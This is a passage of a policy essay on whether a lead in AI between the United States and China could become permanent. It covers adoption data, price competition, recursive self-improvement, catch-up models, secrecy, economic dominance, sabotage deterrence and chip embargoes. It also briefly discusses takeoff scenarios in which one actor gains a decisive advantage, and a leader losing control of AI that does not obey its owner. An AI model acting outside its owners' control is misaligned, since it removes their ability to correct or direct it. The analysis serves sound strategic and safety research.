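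Daniel Drezner's objection is more serious for anyone applying the theory to AI. He argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the benefits arrive decades later. Ding replies that researchers can get some early idea, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. AI may also spread faster than computers did, because it reaches people through devices they already own. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. If AI could do the work of the engineers Ding considers so important, a country could spread it with far fewer of them, and having the best model would matter more.

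Ding's theory doesn't settle which country is ahead. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite him to argue for focusing on deployment, where they think China may be years ahead. Ding himself thinks the United States is well placed to win the contest to spread AI, as long as it doesn't turn away the foreign students who add to its supply of engineers.

### More than one race

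In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND divide the competition with China into five races. They believe the United States has a narrow lead in building the most capable AI and a weaker position in the other four.

| Race | American weakness | What they want Washington to do |
|---|---|---|
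| Innovation | Chinese models are only months behind | Secure power, chips and talent; enforce export controls; guard against spies |
| National security | Agencies buy slowly and get new models late | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
| The economy | China is ahead in factory automation, and Americans fear for their jobs | Subsidise AI in industry and retrain workers |
| The world's AI infrastructure | American investment goes mostly to rich countries | Help finance data centres and cloud access in poorer ones |
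| The "race to the bottom" on safety | Both countries are tempted to cut corners | Rehearse for disasters and cooperate with China on safety |

Both countries should want to avoid the last race. A country can do well in one of the other four and badly in another, so there may be no overall winner.

Kahl developed this idea in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, forecasting an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity. American companies, with about 70% of the world's AI compute against China's 10%, would keep the lead in the most advanced services. Chinese companies would spread slightly worse but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl thought American sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would make this outcome more likely. China has since refused the H200, and Washington has restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so those companies have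 fewer chips for serving foreign customers than Kahl expected. This shortage matters less for open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own chips.

### Are customers locked in?

A lead in AI would be more valuable if customers found it hard to leave. Network effects, the classic reason customers stay, are weak for chatbots. A lawyer doesn't get better answers from Claude because other lawyers use it too. Popular models do attract people who build tools for them, and among open models this currently favours China. Developers can build on each other's versions of an open model, and *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

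Switching between AI models is easy for simple uses. A company that sends questions to one model can often send them to another by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. Switching is harder when AI agents have access to the company's internal systems, because each replacement needs new security checks. Switching chips is harder still. Most software written for Nvidia's CUDA would need rewriting to run on Huawei's equivalent, as BCG (2026) points out. A large company can still use both American and Chinese technology. Apple, for example, uses Alibaba's AI in China and OpenAI's elsewhere.

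User data may help the leader more. When a programmer rejects a model's code, the AI company learns where its model fails, and a company with more customers sees more failures. But business customers often forbid AI companies to train on their data, and rivals can buy similar examples or get them through distillation.

Economies of scale also favour large companies. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that is $10 for each of 100 million customers but $100 for each of 10 million. The developer of an open-weight model still pays this cost, but other companies can sell access to the model without paying any of it, which pushes prices down.

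Prices can fall quickly. In January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was less than two months old, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Luong, and cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. The saving may have been smaller than those prices suggest, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same work. If Kimi needed twice as many, it would have cost about half as much as GPT-5.2 for the same work.

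### If models are interchangeable, why do the leaders earn so much?

Kahl considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models marginal for many everyday tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, according to Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). If most work were like this, customers would choose the cheapest model and nobody would earn much from having the best one.

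But sales of the best models have grown enormously. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

Differences in how much tasks are worth can explain both facts. Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while the best model costs $12 and succeeds 80% of the time. On a task worth $1,000, the customer gains an average of $788 with the best model and $598 with the cheap one, so the extra $10 hardly matters. On a task worth $5, the customer gains an average of $1 with the cheap model and loses an average of $8 with the best one. As models take on longer and more valuable work, more customers have reason to pay for quality.

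This revenue shows that customers will pay for better models, but it doesn't show that they are locked in. OpenAI launched ChatGPT months before Anthropic released Claude, yet Anthropic still found customers. High revenue doesn't guarantee a profit either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, mainly because of expensive computing contracts. If a model stays ahead for only a few months, its developer has to keep spending to maintain its premium. Where models become interchangeable, Teece's argument about complementary assets suggests that the profit will go to the owners of whatever customers need alongside them, such as chips or data centres.

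### China's cheap models and ambitious targets

China's government has made widespread use the centre of its AI policy. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the AI+ plan, which calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets a target of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

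These targets are easier to meet than they sound, because the devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. Many people will count toward them by replacing an old phone, whether or not they use its AI features. A separate plan for manufacturing is closer to what Ding has in mind. It aims to select 1,000 companies to serve as examples and to develop service companies that understand both AI and industry, according to CSET's English translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

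Free open-weight models support this policy by making AI cheap to adopt. They also suit companies that are short of chips and have domestic customers who are reluctant to pay for software. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also offered to cut some data centres' electricity bills by up to half, according to Luong.

Good evidence shows that developers around the world like Chinese models, but the evidence of how much work the models do is weaker. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports a Chinese official's figure of more than 10 billion total downloads. That is more than one for every person on Earth, which suggests that automated systems made many of them. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes growing use of DeepSeek across Africa.

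OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, measures use more directly. In a late 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it found that Chinese open models had processed about 13% of its tokens over the previous year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and save money, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, says businesses have been slower to adopt their open models than closed ones.

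Luong thinks factories could give China a more lasting advantage. Cheap models make it affordable to put AI into robots and production lines, and developers can use the data these generate to improve the next models. American chip controls do little to interrupt this loop, and American companies can't easily buy the data. So far this is mostly a prediction, since a model trained on one factory's machines may not be much use in another.

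China has a lot of robots to learn from. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to BCG. BCG also says China has half as many robots per worker as the United States, while Klaassen and McDonald say it has overtaken Germany and Japan on that measure, and those two countries usually rank above the United States. The disagreement may come from how each source counts workers. By Klaassen and McDonald's figures, China has 105 million manufacturing workers and the United States has 13 million, so China would need about eight times as many robots to match it per worker. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so their numbers measure automation more than AI.

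### Which country uses AI more?

Even within the United States, estimates of AI use range from a fifth of businesses to more than four-fifths, depending largely on the question asked. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about use in any business function, the figure rose to 17.3%, as the Economic Innovation Group noted. By May 2026 it had reached 19.8%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

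These surveys count a corner shop and a multinational as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same survey to show that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer parts of the business. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a much higher rate of AI use among workers than among firms, perhaps partly because some people use AI without their employer's knowledge.

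The highest estimates come from less representative groups or broader definitions. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of executives, asked about AI technology of any kind. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had taken part in its own training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Chinese figures, which come without details of what counts as use, are from government officials, including one quoted in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

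| Country | Group | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All firms, May 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| United States | Firms with at least 250 employees, first half of 2026 | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| United States | Workers, November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| United States | Firms in a survey of executives, around the end of 2025 | 78% | *Firm Data on AI* |
| United States | Small businesses from Goldman Sachs's programme, August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |
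| China | Large and medium-sized firms, July 2026 | More than 30% | Global Times |
| China | Manufacturers above a minimum size, autumn 2026 | More than 30% | Global Times |

The closest comparison is between large American firms (37%) and large and medium-sized Chinese firms (just over 30%). The questions probably differ too much to say which country is ahead, but the figures don't support the claim that China is years ahead.

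Microsoft uses the same method for both countries. In an earlier edition, it estimated that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States and 15.4% in China used AI, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft relies partly on data from Windows computers and has to estimate use on phones and other systems, which could distort the figure for China. Other measures favour China. BCG cites a projection that China would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* survey, 81% of Chinese companies were using AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% of companies worldwide.

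Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which 72% of Chinese people trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. That should help China, but Microsoft's figures suggest that Americans use AI more despite trusting it less.

The United States also has a lower rate of AI use than many countries that have no frontier models. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranks it 21st, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI in the first quarter, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. A country can adopt AI widely without inventing it. But this measure counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day, so it is a poor guide to how much each country gains.

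By early 2026 the gains were still small. In *Firm Data on AI*, which covers the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. American executives expected it to raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three years. This fits the long delay Ding describes between invention and benefit, though AI agents have become much more capable since the survey.

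### Does a better model make a better army?

In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. Germany won partly because it concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions and gave their crews radios. Horowitz's theory that military innovations spread slowly when they require reorganisation applies to AI too. An army has to connect a model to secure networks, test it, train people to use it and choose which decisions to leave to people. Even if the model finds targets faster, the army still needs enough missiles to hit them.

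Kahl and Mitre think the United States is bad at adopting AI for military use. The Pentagon buys slowly and resists changes to how it works, while China's government requires companies and the armed forces to share technology. China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic. But China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how well its forces would use AI in combat.

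Anthropic argues that military AI will spread quickly, and that a government could field new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". The speed of adoption matters a great deal when the lead in models is short. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but the American military takes 24 months to field a new ability and China's takes 12. China would field it five months earlier. If both militaries took one month, the United States would keep its full seven-month lead.

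A better model could plausibly give a country an advantage in hacking within weeks, because a model that finds a flaw in software can exploit it without new equipment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in a month than they had in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same access could have started just as quickly. Updating drones that an army already owns could also be fast, but a new fleet of autonomous ships would take years to build even with a better model.

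## What could make a first mover's lead permanent?

A lead of about half a year gives most companies and armies little time to benefit from a better model. The same lead could matter far more at the start of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do the research that produces better ones, because the leader's models might then improve faster than anyone could copy them.

### The argument for a runaway lead

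In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the leader's head start over its nearest rival with the length of the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If takeoff lasts 20 years, several projects will probably go through it together, and a six-month head start will matter little.

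Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips also compounds. Laboratories discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so the developer with the most chips learns fastest how to get more out of each one. This effect should grow as AI models do more of the research, because the models also run on chips. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese rental of chips abroad and the distillation of American models, and closed gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

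The lower end of that range is plausible without any compounding. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, that is worth about 11 months. A 24-month lead would take about 170 times China's compute at the same rate, so the upper end depends on the feedback loop. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back companies that compete with it. Even so, it doesn't predict a permanent victory, since it rejects the idea of a finish line.

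A leader could protect its position further by using its best models only for its own research, so that rivals couldn't distill them. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models internal. The employees were worried about safety, not competition, but keeping the models internal would still prevent rivals from distilling them.

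### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The gap in capability between a leader and a follower is whatever the leader has gained during the follower's lag. If the leader's pace is steady,

gap = leader's pace × lag

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some scale of capability and its rival is six months behind. The gap is 5 points. If the leader speeds up sixfold, to 60 points a year, and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to 30 points, even though the rival is also improving six times as fast as before.

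Something like this may have begun. In November OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well its models, before any post-training, predict unseen pieces of the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A recent model that began solving important open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens.

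*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A rival six months behind OpenAI would have trailed by 0.011 at the old pace and would trail by 0.078 at the new one, seven times as much.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's overall lead has grown sevenfold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly on this measure, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes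 from how OpenAI measured it.

### When does a follower catch up?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a simple model of how a follower catches up. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and both gain 1 point a month. The follower gets 0.8 points of its gain from the leader and 0.2 from its own research.

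If the leader stops, the follower begins by closing the gap at 1 point a month. But the closer it gets, the less it has left to copy. When it is 3 points behind, it gains only 0.6 points a month. The time it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap (6 points), a is the pace of the follower's own research (0.2 points a month) and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning (0.8/6, or 13%). The answer is about 12 months, twice the original lag. A leader that pauses, for example to make its models safer, therefore has longer than its measured lead suggests.

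If the leader moves at a steady pace v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. The table shows this gap for several speeds, and then for a leader that halves what the follower can learn from it. The follower's own research stays at 0.2 points a month throughout.

| Leader's pace (points a month) | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Gap if half as much leaks | Lag if half as much leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
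| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 43.5 | 7.25 | 87 | 14.5 |

If the leader speeds up from 1 point a month to 6, the gap becomes seven times as large, but the lag grows by only about five weeks. If the follower's own research also became six times as fast, the gap would be 36 points and the lag would be exactly six months. Secrecy lengthens the lag much more than a faster leader does. The follower overtakes only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower's own research, which in this example is 0.2 points a month.

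In a fuller version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves. Gan assumes that a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By his equations, the leader covers 10% of that distance in the first six months and 71% in the last six. To stay ahead of the follower, it needs only about 0.9% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed. But if the leader halted, a follower six months behind with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

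These figures illustrate how catching up works and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements. The follower initially depends on the leader for 81% of its progress, but that share is derived from those numbers and nobody has measured it.

A follower that also begins recursive self-improvement will still catch up if the process reaches a limit. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for a year and then stops, at 4,096 times its starting level. A rival that starts six months later and improves at the same rate has 1/64 of the leader's capability while both are improving, then draws level six months after the leader stops. If the rival has fewer chips and doubles only every two months, it reaches the limit 18 months after the leader. In both cases, the lead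 is temporary unless the leader uses those months to stop the rival.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

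These figures come from Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if individual employees work much faster, the company as a whole may not.

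The data include three models that Anthropic hadn't released. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. The measured lag of about half a year is based only on released models, so it would not reflect a lead that is growing inside the laboratories.

OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. It thinks an "avalanche" of advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably come to pre-training as soon as 2027.

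AI has done less well when working on its own. METR had six models try to beat a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster, and that people need roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but many weren't very original. The unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic are newer than the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and may do better.

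Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies is messier than benchmarks. The tasks that OpenAI's models could complete in real use with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. The evidence best fits AI that makes human researchers considerably more productive but can't yet replace the people with the most original ideas.

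### Diminishing returns, chips and power

A feedback loop doesn't always accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of a model's capability takes six months, and every doubling makes the model twice as fast at research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. With no other limit, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 24 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work, the times grow from six months to nine and then 13.5, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

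Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the historical record is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which gives models few attempts and no outside tools.

Chips limit the loop because new ideas have to be tested on them. Suppose 80% of a project's time is spent thinking and programming and 20% waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. Choosing experiments better would raise that limit by getting more from the same chips. Electricity imposes a similar limit once a developer wants to expand, but improving software doesn't require a new power station. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence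 in this conclusion.

Much of the past improvement may also have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds at the frontier, automating research on algorithms would speed up only part of AI progress, and followers that buy or distil good data could keep up with much of the progress that comes from data. But the largest models in the experiment used only a few millionths of the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. AI can also help to produce and filter data.

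### Can the leader keep its methods secret?

Leaders are already trying to limit what rivals learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, published its pre-training record even though it knew this would help competitors see where it stood.

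Automation could make secrets easier to keep. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fade once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important details. Rivals would also have no researchers to hire away. But the laboratory's secrets would all be on computers, which could be hacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states requires level 5. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. METR estimates that Anthropic is already at about that point.

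Stealing a model would be less useful to a country that is short of chips. If the leader runs a million copies of a model as researchers, a thief with a tenth of the chips can run only 100,000. The thief would start with the same model but fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

Secrecy also has to last long enough for the gap to become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI system might dominate a rival 15 steps behind it but not a rival one step behind, so the length of the lag matters less than how much the leader gains during it. Half a year might amount to one step at the old pace but 15 during a fast takeoff.

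### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work. Output could then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

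When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. In Davidson's example, an economy's growth rate rises with its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose a country with 60% of world output starts by growing 6% a year, and everyone else together starts at 4%. The country's share of world output rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16.

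For this to work, the leader has to be bigger than all its rivals combined, because countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share above half, as industrialisation greatly raised Britain's. America and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but a country whose output was about to start doubling every year might accept a temporary loss.

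Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Their AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firm could keep most of the profit. A government could forbid such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer.

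He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. The lasting victory would then belong to a group, whose members might worry about being excluded next. If the coalition had 100 equal partners, 51 could exclude the other 49, and 26 of those 51 could then exclude the remaining 25.

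### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

A country's rivals would probably try to stop it from gaining the power to dominate them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this already creates a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence could sabotage its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state would hold back from making such a bid because it expected the others to respond in these ways.

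Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. An AI takeoff is much harder to recognise. METR had Anthropic's cooperation for 11 weeks and still couldn't say whether the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign government relying on spies would usually know less, and might attack too late or over a false alarm. And a cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks.

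In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if a takeoff is obvious, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So sabotage can make a permanent lead less likely, but it can't be relied on to prevent one.

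To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would also have to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. If 200 warheads survive a first strike and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems, even ones designed by superintelligence.

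Nuclear weapons protect a country against conquest better than against economic decline or hacking, so a leader in AI might not need to disarm China to gain most of the world's wealth. Fear of being disarmed is also dangerous, even if unfounded, because it could make a government quick to launch in a crisis.

The leader may also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody gains a decisive advantage from a system that doesn't obey its owner, and that a rapid takeoff makes loss of control more likely. A cautious leader would stop to check its models, which would give followers time to catch up.

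### Could suppliers stop the leader?

The United States would start a takeoff with millions of chips that would keep working whatever its suppliers did. An embargo would therefore come too late to affect a takeoff of only a few months, but it could matter a great deal over a year or two. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Holding the leader's compute constant in his equations stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 32. If suppliers cut off the leader but kept selling to a rival with a tenth of its compute, the rival would match the leader's compute after about 20 months.

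Taiwan can hardly impose an embargo alone, because it needs American protection. A joint embargo by Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be harder to punish. They would have a reason to consider it if they thought the United States was about to become powerful enough to ignore them, and their bargaining power would be greatest before that happened. A war over Taiwan could have a similar effect without an embargo, although it would cut off the leader's rivals as well.

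Advanced AI could help the leader replace its suppliers. Anthropic expects it to shorten semiconductor research. But the AI would still have to wait for physical tests, and each wafer spends about three months in the factory. If engineers needed 20 rounds of tests, one after another, to perfect a process, the tests would take five years. An AI that learned as much from four rounds would need one year, plus the time to build the factory and its machines.

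The leader would also have to reproduce ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors and Japan's photoresists, which depend on tacit knowledge. Robots and better simulations might eventually shorten this work, but the first generation of robots would need chips and parts from the existing suppliers. Davidson therefore considers it especially plausible that the leader would separate gradually, building its own industry while continuing to trade.
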